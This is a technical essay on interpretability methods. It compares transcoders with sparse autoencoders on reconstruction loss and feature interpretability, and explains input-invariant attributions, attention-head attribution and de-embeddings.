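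SAEs from different places in a model are hard to compare even with each other. Lieberum et al. found that SAEs on the residual stream raised the loss more than SAEs on MLP outputs. They suggest this is because the residual stream carries everything earlier layers pass on, while one MLP output is only a small part of it. On a different model, He et al. found that residual-stream SAEs generally did best on all their measures, including the loss.

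Even an MLP-out SAE has an easier task than a transcoder, because it receives its target as its input. The task is difficult only because the SAE must use few active features. Without that limit, an SAE for GPT-2 small could copy the 768 numbers in the MLP output exactly by using 1,536 features, with one for positive values of each number and one for negative values. About 768 of these features would be active on every token.

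A transcoder has to compute the layer's output with a single layer of simple features, rather than copy its input. It would make errors even without a sparsity limit, because a ReLU feature doesn't exactly follow the smooth curve of a GELU neuron.

Newer models may widen the gap. Gemma, Llama and Qwen use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron takes two dot products with the input and multiplies them after applying the nonlinearity to one:

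$$a_i = \sigma(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

Here $g_i$ and $u_i$ are the neuron's two vectors of input weights. When both dot products are large and positive, doubling them roughly quadruples the neuron's activation. A ReLU feature grows linearly once it is active, so a transcoder may need several features to approximate one neuron over its whole range.

However, a neuron's activation is easier to detect from the input than from the output. Whether a GPT-2 neuron activates depends on a single dot product with the input, so one encoder vector can track it closely. In the output, the neuron's contribution is mixed with those of 3,071 others in only 768 dimensions, and an SAE has to separate it from them. Since these considerations favor different methods, only experiments can show which reaches a lower loss.

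Even if the transcoder's loss turns out slightly higher, someone who wants to trace circuits through the layer may find the difference worth paying.

### The comparison of 2024

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with MLP-out SAEs on GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. For each model, they trained several transcoders and several SAEs with different values of $\lambda$, chosen separately for the two kinds. They then measured L0 and spliced-in loss on the same 3.2 million tokens of web text, using the losses of the intact and mean-ablated models as bounds.

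On all three models, the transcoders' curve was as good as the SAEs' or better, and their advantage seemed to grow on the larger models. Dunefsky and colleagues cautiously concluded that replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder is no worse than using an SAE on the layer's output. This was a surprisingly good result for transcoders, because an SAE receives its target as input.

The main weakness of the comparison is the learning rate. Because their computing power was limited, Dunefsky and colleagues tuned the rate on transcoders and used the same one for SAEs. If it was too low for the SAEs, part of the gap would come from the SAEs ending training further from their best possible loss. The researchers acknowledge that SAEs might have outperformed transcoders with other settings.

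The evidence that the gap widens with model size is weaker still. Only the two Pythia models belong to the same family, so they give the only comparison between sizes of the same design. The learning rate may also suit SAEs worse on some models than on others, which could produce a widening gap even if size had no effect.

### Results on other models

Two months after the paper, Lieberum and colleagues reported the opposite. They trained JumpReLU transcoders with about 16,400 features each on the MLP layers of Gemma 2 2B. At the same L0, these transcoders raised the model's loss more than MLP-out SAEs did.

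They trained the transcoders almost exactly as they trained their SAEs, with two exceptions. Only the SAE code subtracts $b_{dec}$ from the input before encoding it, and only the SAE's encoder matrix starts as the transpose of its decoder matrix, so that each feature initially reads the direction it writes. Neither step makes sense for a transcoder, because its input and output are different kinds of vector. The transpose initialization gives SAEs a head start, and He et al., who also use it, report that an SAE begins training with a reconstruction error near zero.

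Paulo and colleagues compared TopK versions of the two methods on Pythia-160M, a model about the size of GPT-2 small. The table shows how much each replacement raised the model's loss.

| Active features | MLP-out SAE | Plain transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.10% | 1.23% |
| 64 | 0.79% | 1.46% |

For a model with a loss of 3.30, these increases would be 0.036 for the sparse autoencoder and 0.041 for the transcoder with 32 active features, and 0.026 and 0.048 with 64. The difference is small with 32 features and larger with 64, but the transcoder's result with 64 is odd, because doubling the number of active features should have lowered its loss. Variation between training runs may explain this, and two settings on one small model are too few to determine the size of the gap.

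Skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path from input to output, did better in the same experiments. On Pythia-160M they raised the loss less than the MLP-out SAEs did. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) also found that a skip connection lowers FVU at a given L0 on Gemma 3.

L0 doesn't count the skip connection, which contributes to the output on every token and uses every dimension of the input. A skip transcoder with 32 active features therefore computes its output from more than those 32 features. Adding a skip connection to the SAE wouldn't make the comparison fair, because the SAE could then copy its input to its output and ignore its features. The comparison is still useful for choosing between the two if the researcher doesn't mind leaving the linear part of the layer undivided into features, but it doesn't show that sparse features alone predict the layer's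 output as well as an SAE reconstructs it.

For larger models, Paulo and colleagues trained only skip transcoders. Their SAEs for Gemma explain just 17 to 22 per cent of the variance (an FVU of about 0.8), so an advantage over them is weak evidence for transcoders.

The other large collections add little on this question. For Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues trained both MLP-out SAEs and transcoders on all 32 layers, each in two widths, and evaluated them on 50 million tokens. They discuss the effects of width and TopK but draw no conclusion about how transcoders compare with MLP-out SAEs. McDougall and colleagues released both kinds for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, but their evaluation compares transcoders that have skip connections to transcoders that don't, rather than to SAEs. Researchers could run the missing comparison on either collection without training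 anything new.

### Why the results disagree

The three direct comparisons of plain transcoders with MLP-out SAEs differ in several ways at once.

| Comparison | Model | Sparsity | Training tokens | Lower loss at equal L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunefsky and colleagues | GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B | L1 | 60 million | Transcoder, or level |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | JumpReLU | 4 billion | SAE |
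| Paulo and colleagues | Pythia-160M | TopK | 8 billion | SAE |

Lieberum and colleagues list four possible reasons for the reversal. Transcoders might scale less well than SAEs to larger models or to newer designs with gated MLP layers. JumpReLU might help SAEs more than transcoders. One of the two teams might have made a mistake in its code. Finally, other differences in training might have favoured SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues point out that the 2024 runs used a low learning rate and no method of preventing dead features, unlike most SAE research of the time.

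The first explanation probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because the plain transcoder still did worse on Pythia-160M, a small model with ordinary, ungated MLP layers. An error in the Gemma transcoder code can't explain that result, since Paulo and colleagues used their own code. An error in the 2024 SAEs remains possible.

JumpReLU alone can't account for both unfavourable results, because Paulo and colleagues used TopK. But JumpReLU and TopK both avoid most of the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes, and SAEs might benefit more from this than transcoders do. Both later teams also trained on far more data, which would help SAEs more if the SAEs of 2024 were undertrained. Because both teams changed the activation function and the amount of data together, we can't separate the two effects using the published results.

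Tuning probably helped transcoders in one comparison and SAEs in the other. The learning rate used in 2024 suited transcoders, whereas Lieberum and colleagues applied a procedure developed for SAEs to transcoders with minimal changes. Each team found that the method it had tuned for did better. Paulo and colleagues' results are some evidence against transcoders here, but there are too few of them to settle the matter.

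Width is another possible factor. The Gemma transcoders have about seven times as many features as input dimensions, compared with 32 times in the 2024 experiments. If imitating one gated neuron takes several features, a narrow dictionary would hurt a transcoder more than an SAE. None of the three teams tested this by comparing both methods at several widths.

A convincing test would use one model, tune the learning rate separately for each method, and repeat the whole sparsity–loss curve with different random seeds and widths. Until someone runs it, the best estimate is that a plain transcoder raises the model's loss somewhat more than a well-trained MLP-out SAE does. On Pythia-160M, the difference was between 0.1 and 0.7 per cent of the loss. The 2024 claim that transcoders carry no such penalty has not held up as a general rule.

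### Replacing many layers at once

All of these comparisons replace one layer at a time and leave the rest of the model intact. This is an easy test, because even a large error in one MLP layer's output is usually only a small error in the residual stream. Circuit analysis usually needs transcoders in many layers, and this error tends to grow as more layers are replaced.

Errors build up in two ways. First, each transcoder adds its error to the residual stream, where it remains for all later layers. If twelve transcoders each add an error of squared length 1, in orthogonal directions, the total error has squared length 12. Second, each transcoder after the first receives inputs that differ from its training data, because researchers train transcoders on activations from the intact model. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 0.5 and a value of 0.6 in the intact model. If errors from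 earlier layers lower the value to 0.4, its activation drops from 0.6 to zero, and the feature contributes nothing to the output. Attention layers also receive the altered stream and may move information from the wrong positions.

Adding up the single-layer increases in loss therefore doesn't give the total increase. The percentage recovered also becomes less informative. Suppose transcoders in all twelve layers of a small model raise its loss from 3.30 to 3.80, and mean-ablating all twelve layers raises it to 8.30. The transcoders recover 90 per cent, which looks better than the 80 per cent in the single-layer example. But the increase in loss is more than twelve times as large as in that example, and the model gives the correct token about 39 per cent less probability than before.

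When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP layers of their 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, the resulting model chose the same next token as the original in only about half of cases. Per-layer transcoders have fewer decoder weights, so they should match the original even less often.

For this reason, researchers who trace circuits on a particular prompt usually prevent the errors from accumulating. Ameisen and colleagues add back the difference between each MLP layer's true output and the transcoder's prediction, and they keep the attention patterns fixed at their original values. The model with transcoders then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The errors still appear in the analysis as separate, unexplained terms. If much of the influence on the output passes through these terms, the circuit fails to explain much of the behaviour, even though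 the output matches.

Another approach is to train on the model's predictions directly. For a few of their SAEs and transcoders, McDougall and colleagues added a short final phase of training with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1 + \beta}$$

MSE is the usual reconstruction error, and KL measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when researchers splice in the reconstruction. The factor $\alpha$ rescales the KL term to match the size of the MSE term, so $\beta$ alone sets their relative weight, and the two count equally when $\beta = 1$.

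This training puts more weight on errors that affect the model's predictions. But when each transcoder is trained separately, it isn't prepared for inputs that other transcoders have altered. Training all the transcoders together could prepare them, but later ones might then learn to correct the errors of earlier ones, which the original MLP layers never had to do.

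## Judging whether the features can be interpreted

A transcoder that closely matches an MLP layer doesn't help explain the layer unless people can tell what the transcoder's features respond to. Researchers therefore check whether a person, or a language model in place of one, can describe each feature. The full procedure has three steps.

1. **Collect.** Run the transcoder over a large body of text and keep the passages on which the feature activates most strongly.
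2. **Describe.** Look for what those passages have in common and write it down in a phrase.
3. **Test.** Use the description to predict whether the feature activates on passages that played no part in writing it, and compare the predictions with the real activations.

The third step guards against a common mistake, because people find patterns in almost any handful of examples. If a feature's ten strongest passages all come from match reports, the label "sport" fits all of them, even if the feature responds to numbers. New passages with recipes and share prices would reveal the error, because the feature would respond to the numbers in those too.

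### The blind comparison of 2024

Dunefsky and colleagues carried out the first two steps by hand. They drew 50 random features from a transcoder for layer 15 of Pythia-410M and 50 from an SAE trained on the same layer's input, then shuffled them. For each feature, a human rater looked at the passages that activated it most and recorded whether they showed a pattern, without knowing which network the feature came from. The researchers looked up the origins only after the rater had finished all 100.

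| Rating | Transcoder | MLP-in SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 41 | 38 |
| – of these, context-free | 6 | 16 |
| Possibly interpretable | 8 | 8 |
| Uninterpretable | 1 | 4 |

The rater's notes illustrate the standard. One interpretable feature activated on phrases about short amounts of time. A feature marked "maybe" seemed related to boredom. An uninterpretable one activated on "Whats" in "WhatsApp", "Thanks" after an advertisement notice, and the fragment "olog". "Context-free" features activated on one or two particular tokens wherever they appeared, such as "oc" in the middle of "vocabulary" and "advocates".

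An MLP-in SAE was the right baseline here, although an MLP-out SAE is the right one for comparing losses. The passages that activate a feature depend on its encoder vector and on the activations that vector is applied to. A transcoder takes the MLP layer's input, so the SAE should take the same input. Otherwise, a difference in ratings might come from using activations from different places in the model rather than from the training objective.

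The transcoder and the SAE were also closely matched. The transcoder had an L0 of 44.04 and a spliced-in loss of 3.35 nats (the unit for losses computed with natural logarithms), while the SAE had an L0 of 47.85 and a loss of 3.36 nats. Sparser features are generally easier to interpret, so a large gap in L0 would have made the comparison unfair.

Dunefsky and colleagues concluded that transcoder features are about as interpretable as SAE features. The counts are consistent with that conclusion, but also with many others.

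### How little 50 features can establish

Take the uninterpretable features, 1 against 4. Suppose the two networks were equally good, and chance alone decided how the five bad features fell into two groups of 50. The probability that at most one of them would land in the transcoder's group is

$$\frac{\binom{50}{0}\binom{50}{5} + \binom{50}{1}\binom{50}{4}}{\binom{100}{5}} \approx 0.028 + 0.153 = 0.181$$

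The two-sided Fisher test gives p ≈ 0.36, since an equally uneven split in the SAE's favour is just as likely. If the two networks were equally good, more than a third of such experiments would still produce a gap this large. If the true shares were 2 and 8 per cent, a researcher would need to rate over 200 features from each network to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent level.

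The small sample also weakens the claim that transcoder and SAE features are equally interpretable. In the sample, 82 per cent of the transcoder's features and 76 per cent of the SAE's were interpretable, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 points in the SAE's favour to 22 points in the transcoder's.

The counts of context-free features are more informative. These made up 6 of the transcoder's 41 interpretable features and 16 of the SAE's 38, and the same test gives p ≈ 0.01. This is one of several comparisons that the table allows, and it rests on one person's judgement, so it needs repeating. A plausible reason for the difference is that the SAE has to reproduce everything in the layer's input, including the current token, while the transcoder needs only what affects the layer's output. A feature that repeats the current token is easy to describe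 but gives little information about what the model computes from context.

### Letting a language model write and score the explanations

Nobody can rate hundreds of thousands of features by hand, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues built a pipeline in which language models write a description of each feature and then test the description (*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, 2024). In January 2025, Paulo and colleagues used it to compare transcoders with SAEs.

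They recorded each feature's activations on 10 million tokens and sorted the activating passages into ten groups by activation strength. The explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, received four 32-token passages from each group, with the active tokens highlighted, and wrote a description of the feature. The same model then acted as scorer, using the description in up to three tests.

- **Detection.** The scorer reads 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 that don't, and decides for each whether the feature activates anywhere in it.
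- **Fuzzing.** The passages have some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the marks are on tokens that activate the feature.
- **Simulation.** The scorer predicts how strongly the feature activates at each token. The score is the correlation with the true activations.

Guessing gives about 50 per cent on detection and fuzzing. A description can score well on one and badly on the other. Suppose a feature activates on "the" only before the name of a newspaper, and the description mentions only the word "the". The scorer would do well at fuzzing, because it would recognise correctly marked tokens, but badly at detection, because nearly every passage contains "the". Simulation costs at least five times as much as the others, so Paulo and colleagues ran it on only 50 features per network, against 500 for detection and fuzzing.

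To see whether such scores agree with human judgement, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues asked people to rate 81 descriptions of SAE features against 700 passages. The rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. These correlations are high enough to compare averages over hundreds of features, but too low to trust the score of any single feature.

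### The comparison of 2025

Paulo and colleagues trained SAEs on the MLP outputs of four models and transcoders for the same layers. Plain transcoders appear only for Pythia-160M, and the larger models have only skip transcoders. All scores in the table are percentages.

| Model | Active features | Transcoder type | Fuzzing, SAE | Fuzzing, transcoder | Detection, SAE | Detection, transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
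| Pythia-160M | 32 | plain | 74.6 | 85.4 | 70.2 | 78.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 32 | skip | 74.6 | 86.4 | 70.2 | 80.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | plain | 71.8 | 83.7 | 67.2 | 77.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | skip | 71.8 | 86.9 | 67.2 | 81.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | skip | 78.4 | 89.5 | 72.7 | 83.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | skip | 77.2 | 85.7 | 71.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | skip | 80.5 | 84.6 | 75.8 | 79.6 |

The transcoders scored higher than the SAEs in every comparison, by 4 to 15 points. On Pythia-160M with 32 active features, the scorer made about 43 per cent fewer fuzzing errors with the plain transcoder than with the SAE, and the correlation in the simulation test was 0.46, compared with 0.28 for the SAE. Adding the skip connection raised the scores on that model by only 1 to 4 points, so most of the improvement there comes from the transcoder objective.

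Paulo and colleagues give no error bars, but chance in the choice of features is unlikely to explain the differences in scores. If the scores of individual features had a standard deviation of about 15 points (an assumed figure), the standard error of a difference between two groups of 500 would be about one point. The table can't rule out variation between training runs as an explanation.

The descriptions of transcoder features were also more accurate for weak activations, and the scorer produced fewer false positives with them. The networks scored about the same on two other measures, sparse probing and feature absorption. Sparse probing checks whether a few features are enough to classify texts by properties such as language or sentiment. Feature absorption occurs when a specific feature activates in place of a general one. For example, a feature for words that start with "L" may not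 activate on "lion" because a separate "lion" feature is active. Detection scores barely reflect such gaps, since few of the 50 non-activating passages will happen to contain "lion".

The main reservation is that the transcoders were compared with MLP-out SAEs, so the result mixes the effect of the training objective with the effect of reading a different vector. The choice of vector may matter, since Paulo, Mallen and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream scored slightly better than SAEs on MLP outputs. An MLP-in SAE, like the one in the 2024 comparison, might therefore close part of the gap. The result still applies to a choice between a transcoder and an MLP-out SAE, but it is weaker evidence for the broader claim that imitating a computation yields more interpretable features than reconstructing a vector.

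So the two comparisons are compatible. The second, which held the target fixed, showed a difference of ten points, and the first, which held the input fixed, was too small to detect a difference of that size.

### Later evidence

Other papers now cite the 2025 result. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025), for instance, cites it as a finding about transcoders in general. But these citations don't replicate the result, and the independent evidence on transcoder features is much more mixed.

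*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) reports a human check of transcoder features from a model trained on gene data instead of text. Of 20 random features from a layer-12 transcoder, 7 consistently activated on particular genes or gene families. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15 to 59 per cent.

That is far worse than 41 out of 50, but the raters used a stricter standard. They rejected a feature that activated on the token "OL" in the names of several genes, and another that activated on a "2" at the end of a name. Under the rules of the 2024 comparison, both would probably have passed as interpretable, context-free features. A percentage of interpretable features is therefore hard to judge without knowing the rule the raters used.

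There are also doubts about the automated scores themselves. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with randomized weights. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well as SAEs for the trained models. A random network has learned nothing, but its vectors still depend on the input tokens, so an SAE can find features that track those tokens. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that the features reflect anything the model learned. The work concerns SAEs, but the same problem may also apply to transcoders.

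### Top examples flatter a feature

Judging a feature only by its strongest activations can be misleading. If a feature activates 10,000 times in a corpus, its top 20 activations are only 0.2% of the total. The uninterpretable feature from the 2024 comparison would have passed as a "WhatsApp" feature if judged only by its strongest examples.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues measured the effect by writing descriptions from the strongest examples only. These descriptions were shorter, more specific and better at ruling out passages where the feature was inactive, but they missed many of the weaker activations. Researchers who also test only on strong examples won't detect this problem. The 2025 comparison avoided this by sampling evenly across all ten groups.

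Weak activations are harder to interpret even when the test doesn't use a written description. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, showed people five passages, four of which activated the same feature, and asked them to find the odd one out, which they would do 20 per cent of the time by guessing. On 56 features from MLP-out SAEs, people were right 65 per cent of the time on average, and 78 per cent when the four passages came from the strongest activations.

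A balanced test set also makes a description look better than it is. Suppose a description correctly flags 80 per cent of the passages that activate a feature and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others. Its detection score on a balanced set is 85 per cent. But if the feature activates in one passage in a thousand, then among a million ordinary passages the description correctly flags 800 and wrongly flags 99,900, so fewer than one flagged passage in a hundred activates the feature. Paulo and Belrose mention an attempt to run a model on activations predicted from descriptions, and false positives like these may help to explain its mostly negative results.

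### When a feature activates and what it writes

Detection, fuzzing and simulation all test when a feature activates, without using its decoder vector. Swapping the decoder vectors of two transcoder features would therefore leave both features' scores unchanged, even though the transcoder's output would be wrong whenever either feature was active.

This gap matters more for transcoders than for SAEs. An SAE is trained to reproduce its own input, so what a feature detects is a fair guide to what it writes. A transcoder feature can detect one thing and write something different. In a circuit, the feature's effect on later layers depends on what it writes.

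An experiment on SAEs shows that automated interpretability scores depend little on the decoder. In one test from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), every decoder vector had to stay close to its random starting direction during training, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The constrained SAEs scored 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary ones.

To learn what a feature does, researchers have to change it and watch how the model responds. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, point out that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well, and they reserve the strongest claims for features backed by such interventions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues turned the idea into a score. They strengthen a feature while the model writes, show the resulting text to a second model, and measure how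 much more probability the second model assigns to the feature's description than it does when shown ordinary output.

One SAE feature in Gemma 2 9B made the model produce words about reputation, but it had no simple description in terms of its inputs, and its detection score was only 0.6. Across the features tested, fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation. Discarding every feature with a low fuzzing score will therefore remove some whose effects are easy to describe. In their work on Qwen-3, Hanna and Ameisen use both kinds of evidence. They label transcoder features by hand from the strongest examples, then often intervene on a feature to check its label.

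## Separating input-dependent from input-invariant contributions

Suppressing a feature on one prompt shows what depends on it there, but not whether the effect will occur in other texts. To address this problem, Dunefsky and colleagues' circuit analysis splits the effect of one transcoder feature on a later one into two factors. One is the earlier feature's activation, which changes with the input. The other is a fixed weight between the two features, which researchers can compute from the trained transcoders without running any text through the model.

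### Why an attribution through the original layer changes with the input

Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a researcher who wants to know which MLP-in SAE features activate a particular MLP-out SAE feature. One of the input features responds to Polish surnames. The researcher takes a prompt that contains such a surname and patches the feature, replacing its activation with its value from another prompt. The output feature turns off, so the Polish-surname feature mattered on the original prompt.

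The experiment doesn't rule out that an English surname would activate the output feature just as well, in which case "responds to Polish surnames" is the wrong description. It also doesn't rule out prompts on which the Polish-surname feature is active and the output feature isn't. Patching more prompts would help, but each experiment gives information about only one prompt.

Gradients are cheaper than patching and have the same limitation. To estimate an attribution, a researcher multiplies the earlier feature's activation $z$ by the derivative of the later feature's activation $z'$ with respect to it. With $y$ for the MLP layer's output, this is

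$$z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial z} = z\,\frac{\partial z'}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial z}$$

The last factor is a derivative of the original MLP layer. It depends on the slope of each neuron's nonlinear function at that neuron's current input, which changes with the text. So both the activation and the number that multiplies it vary from text to text.

A layer with two ReLU neurons is enough to show the problem.

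| Neuron | Input weights | Bias | Output weights | Activation on (2, 1) | Activation on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 | (0.6, 0.6) | 2 | 1 |
| B | (1, 1) | −2 | (0.4, 0) | 1 | 0 |

The layer returns (1.6, 1.2) on the first input and (0.6, 0.6) on the second. Suppose an SAE feature on the input side has the decoder vector (1, 0) and activates at 2 on the first input and 1 on the second, and a feature on the output side has the encoder vector (1, 0.5).

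A small increase in the input feature's activation raises neuron A by the same amount, and each unit of neuron A adds 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 to the output feature. On the first input, neuron B is also active and adds another 0.4 per unit. The derivative is therefore 1.3 on the first input and 0.9 on the second. The attributions are 2 × 1.3 = 2.6 and 1 × 0.9 = 0.9. A researcher who measured only the first input would predict 1.3 for the second instead of 0.9. In GPT-2 small, all 3,072 neurons of an MLP layer can change their slopes in this way.

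Averaging the attributions over many texts gives a single number for each pair of features. But that number doesn't show how important the connection is on a particular text, and it depends on which texts the researcher chose.

### Deriving the attribution between two transcoder features

With transcoders, the derivative of the original MLP layer no longer appears. Take a feature in a later layer, with encoder vector $f'_{enc}$ and bias $b'$. If $x$ is the residual stream just before that layer's MLP, the feature's activation is

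$$z' = \text{ReLU}(f'_{enc} \cdot x + b')$$

This ignores LayerNorm for now. The derivation by Dunefsky and colleagues has four steps.

1. **Assume that the later feature is active.** ReLU then leaves its input unchanged, so the activation is $f'_{enc} \cdot x + b'$, a linear function of the residual stream.
2. **Expand the stream.** Because $x$ is a sum of earlier outputs, an earlier MLP layer with input $x_l$ contributes $f'_{enc} \cdot \text{MLP}_l(x_l)$.
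3. **Replace the earlier MLP layer with its transcoder.** If the transcoder is accurate, $\text{MLP}_l(x_l)$ is close to $\sum_i z_i f_{dec,i} + b_{dec}$, where $f_{dec,i}$ is the decoder vector of the transcoder's feature $i$.
4. **Expand again.** The earlier layer's contribution becomes $\sum_i z_i\,(f_{dec,i} \cdot f'_{enc})$ plus a constant.

Each term in the last sum belongs to one earlier feature. The attribution of feature $i$ to the later feature is therefore

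$$\underbrace{z_i}_{\text{input-dependent}} \; \underbrace{(f_{dec,i} \cdot f'_{enc})}_{\text{input-invariant}}$$

The terms $b'$ and $f'_{enc} \cdot b_{dec}$ are the same on every token. They help determine whether the later feature activates, but they can't explain why it activates on one token rather than another.

Ameisen and colleagues call the input-invariant factor a virtual weight. It is how much one unit of the earlier feature's activation raises or lowers the input to the later feature. It acts like a connection between two neurons in adjacent layers of an ordinary network, although it is not stored in the model.

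The transcoder from the earlier worked example can imitate the two-neuron layer. Its first feature has the encoder vector (1, 0), a bias of −0.5 and the decoder vector (1, 1). This is the only active feature on both inputs. If the later feature again has the encoder vector (1, 0.5), the weight between the two features is 1 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5.

| Input | Activation | Weight | Attribution | Contribution of the original layer |
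|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 2.2 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |

The attribution falls to a third because the activation does, while the weight stays at 1.5. The last column is the dot product of the later encoder vector with the two-neuron layer's actual output. The difference between the last two columns is the transcoder's error.

The fixed weights make the surname question easier to answer. In GPT-2 small, Dunefsky and colleagues looked for the layer-0 features with the largest weights to a particular layer-6 feature. One of the top two responds to Eastern European surnames and the other to English ones. This suggests that the layer-6 feature responds to surnames in general. Patching a prompt with one Polish name couldn't support that conclusion.

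The nonlinearity is now inside $z_i$, which is zero until the dot product of the input with the feature's encoder vector is large enough. A transcoder's own derivative also changes between inputs, because only active features contribute to it. But a researcher can explain these changes, unlike those in thousands of GELU slopes, by listing the few dozen features that are active on a token, looking up what each responds to, and seeing which connections are in use.

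A feature's activation depends on the input in a transcoder, just as it does in an SAE, and only the weight between two features is input-invariant. Some descriptions of the method are misleading on this point. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models*, for example, describes transcoders as extracting input-invariant features.

### Attribution through attention heads

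The formula above covers two features at the same token position. Many features depend on earlier tokens, and that information has to pass through attention.

An attention layer consists of several heads that work independently, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small. Each head calculates an attention score for every earlier position, which determines how much it takes from there. It also multiplies the vector from each position by a fixed matrix $W_{OV}$, the value–output matrix, which determines what information it moves. With $a_{ts}$ for the score between the current position $t$ and an earlier position $s$, the head's output at $t$ is

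$$\sum_s a_{ts}\, W_{OV}\, x_s$$

To find how much position $s$ contributes to a later feature through this head, take the dot product of one term with the feature's encoder vector and move the matrix to the other side:

$$f'_{enc} \cdot (a_{ts} W_{OV}\, x_s) = a_{ts}\,(W_{OV}^T f'_{enc}) \cdot x_s$$

The vector $p = W_{OV}^T f'_{enc}$ now acts as an encoder vector at the earlier position. It picks out whatever the head would turn into input for the later feature. Because $x_s$ is also a sum of earlier outputs, the previous derivation applies again, and the attribution of an earlier feature at position $s$ is

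$$z_i \; a_{ts}\,(f_{dec,i} \cdot p)$$

For example, suppose a head takes the second number of the vector at the earlier position, doubles it, and writes the result into the first number at the current position. For the later encoder vector (1, 0.5), this gives $p = (0, 2)$. An earlier feature with decoder vector (1, 1) has a weight of 2 through this head. With an activation of 1.5 and an attention score of 0.4, it contributes 1.5 × 0.4 × 2 = 1.2. On a prompt where the score is 0.1, the same activation contributes 0.3.

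Two factors now depend on the input, and the number of possible routes grows quickly. A layer-0 feature in GPT-2 small can reach a layer-8 feature through any of 96 heads, or through more than 4,000 combinations of two heads in different layers. Each route has its own fixed weight, but the attention scores determine whether the model uses it on a given text.

Dunefsky and colleagues treat the attention scores as fixed at their values on the prompt. This is standard practice, and necessary because the scores depend nonlinearly on the vectors at both positions. As a result, the method can trace what a head moved from one position to another, but not why the head attended to the first position. A feature whose only role is to direct a head's attention gets an attribution of zero.

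Ameisen and colleagues use the same approximation with cross-layer transcoders and describe cases where it misses the main step. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions a visit to "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The attributions led straight from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally". They left out a step found in small models that complete such patterns, in which a head attends to "Sally" because the word before it matches the current word. On a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the attributions led from the letter of the correct option to the answer "B", but did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year.

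### De-embeddings

The first term in the residual stream is the token's embedding, so a researcher can also calculate how strongly each possible token would activate a feature directly. If the columns of $W_E$ are the embeddings of all tokens in the vocabulary, the vector

$$W_E^T f_{enc}$$

has one number per token, the dot product of its embedding with the feature's encoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues call this list the feature's de-embedding. Sorting it takes a fraction of a second and requires no text.

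The highest-scoring tokens for one feature in the layer-0 transcoder of GPT-2 small were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". Dunefsky and colleagues conclude that the feature generally responds to Polish surnames. The label may be slightly too narrow, because "oglu" is a Turkish ending and "chenko" a Ukrainian one.

De-embeddings are most reliable in layer 0, where the residual stream contains only the token embedding, the position embedding and the output of one attention layer. In later layers, the token embedding is one of many terms, so researchers usually look for the layer-0 features with the largest weights to the later feature and read their de-embeddings instead. They can also de-embed the vector $p$ for an attention head, which shows which tokens at earlier positions would activate the feature through that head, such as two-digit numbers in a circuit that predicts years.

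Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of reading in *Circuit Insights* with a method called WeightLens. It goes through the layers in order and takes three steps for each feature.

1. **Find candidate tokens.** Calculate the de-embedding and keep only extreme scores, at least 4 standard deviations from the mean for GPT-2 and 4.5 for the other two models.
2. **Add tokens from earlier features.** Find earlier features whose weights to this one are more than 3 standard deviations from the mean, and add the tokens that already describe them.
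3. **Check.** Run the candidate tokens through the model and discard those that don't activate the feature.

The check is necessary because there are so many tokens and features that some will score high by chance. If the scores of unrelated tokens followed a normal distribution, one or two of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would score more than 4 standard deviations above the mean. Under the same assumption, about 33 of the 24,576 features in an earlier transcoder would score more than 3 standard deviations above it.

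After the check, 58.8 per cent of features in GPT-2 small had a description, compared with 32.7 per cent in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4 per cent in Llama 3.2 1B. These descriptions scored at least as well as ones based on activating texts on whether a language model could use them to write text that activates the feature, and on whether the feature responded more strongly to that text than to random text. They scored worse on whether the feature activates only on what the description covers, which suggests that many of the features also depend on context.

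The percentages are a rough guide to how much fixed weights can explain without any context. In Gemma and Llama, most features did not reliably activate on any token identified from the weights. The share that did was lowest in the middle layers of both models. But the method describes a feature only if a token activates it regardless of context, so the weights of a feature without a description may still be informative when combined with a text.

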